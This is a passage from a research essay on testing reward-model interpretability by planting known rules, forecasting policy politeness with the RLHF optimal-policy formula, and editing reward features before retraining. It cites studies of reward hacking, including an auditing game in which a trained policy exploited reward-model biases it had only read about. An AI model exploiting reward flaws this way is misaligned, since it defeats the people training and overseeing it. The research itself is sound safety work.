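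A planted rule is useful only if the model follows it, so Zhong and colleagues kept only models that were right at least 95% of the time. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) puts rules in the prompt, such as one that applies only if two code words both appear. One model, Tev1-4B, followed such rules 100% of the time under one test condition but only 48% under another. Another reason Zhong and colleagues avoid rules in the prompt is that an interpretability method could succeed by reading the rule instead of finding out how the model computes it.

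A version for reward models could use A and B. Researchers would write answers in all four combinations of correct or wrong and polite or curt, and draw preference labels from each rule using the Bradley-Terry formula. Many of the pairs should differ only in tone. When both answers in such a pair are wrong, A prefers the polite one 62% of the time and B prefers it 50% of the time. The researchers could then train a reward model on each set of labels, check that each model had learned its rule, and give both models to investigators who do not know which is which. If the investigators cannot tell the two models apart using a given method, that method should not be used to claim that a real reward model adds its features.

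### Forecasting what a policy will learn

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests evaluating a reward model through the behaviour of the policy it produces. Michaud and colleagues point out that a bad policy can also result from a failure of the training algorithm. Training another policy on the true reward with the same algorithm helps distinguish such a failure from a flaw in the reward model.

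Michaud and colleagues made this comparison in two Atari games, and their results show that it can be hard to forecast a policy's performance from changes in the reward's output. In Seaquest, their learned reward depended mostly on the score display, which changes when the player wins points. Removing the display made the predicted rewards very noisy, but the score of a policy trained on the learned reward rose from 41% to 58% of the score of one trained on the true reward. In Breakout, where the learned reward did not use the display, the figure went from 39% to 35% when the display was removed. Michaud and colleagues report one result per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the large change in the Seaquest reward's output clearly did not ruin the policy.

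For a language model, the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective gives a numerical forecast. If p₀ is the share of polite answers before training and p is the share afterwards, then among otherwise similar answers

log( p / (1 − p) ) = log( p₀ / (1 − p₀) ) + Δr / β,

where Δr is the amount that politeness adds to the reward. With β = 0.5 and half the answers polite at the start, the two rewards give these shares of polite answers:

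| Answers | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 73% | 50% |
| Correct | 73% | 88% |

This assumes that the policy can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it can't, and half its answers to a set of hard questions are correct whatever it does. Under B, a polite tone then adds 1 point half the time, for an average of 0.5, the same as under A. The best such policy is therefore polite in 73% of its answers under either reward, whether or not they are correct. Even a perfect account of reward B would give a bad forecast if the researcher ignored whether the policy can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

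The auditing game is a real example of this problem. The simulated reward covered only 47 of the biases, but the trained policy also exploited the other five. When Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained models without the synthetic documents, those models showed much less of this behaviour. The policy had apparently generalised from the documents' descriptions of reward models, so nobody could have predicted those five behaviours from the reward alone.

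### Editing the reward and training again

The strongest version of this check is to change a feature in the reward model, predict how the policy will change, and then train the policy to test the prediction. This experiment would help show how an attribute's effect on the reward carries over to a policy trained on that reward, a question Reber and colleagues leave open.

Some experiments come close. In *IR³*, Beigi et al. removed a group of hacking features from their reconstructed reward and trained policies on the rest, but they did not run a control that removed random features. Gaebler et al. changed the weights in a rubric reward and the models' behaviour shifted as intended, but that reward was designed as a sum. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) studies which features of a reward are vulnerable when a policy optimises it, and also assumes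 that the reward is a weighted sum. He et al. trained reward models to rely less on biases the team had found, and tested the result on reward-model benchmarks.

None of these experiments tests whether an ordinary reward model combines two features by adding them. A researcher could test this by fixing the correctness feature at its value for wrong answers, in a layer before the network combines it with tone. They would then train a policy on the edited reward and see whether it still learns to be polite. If the reward model computes A, politeness still adds 0.5 to the reward and 73% of the policy's answers should be polite; if it computes B, politeness now adds nothing and 50% should be. The test works even if the policy cannot tell which of its answers are correct, because the edited reward no longer depends on correctness.

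The replacement value matters a great deal. If the researcher uses the average correctness of 0.5 instead, politeness is worth 0.5 under B as well, and both forecasts are 73%. The experiment also needs a control that edits an unrelated feature with a similar effect on the score, and several training runs for each version of the reward. Five runs each for the original reward, the edited reward and the control would produce 15 policies. The researcher should write down the forecasts before training any of them.
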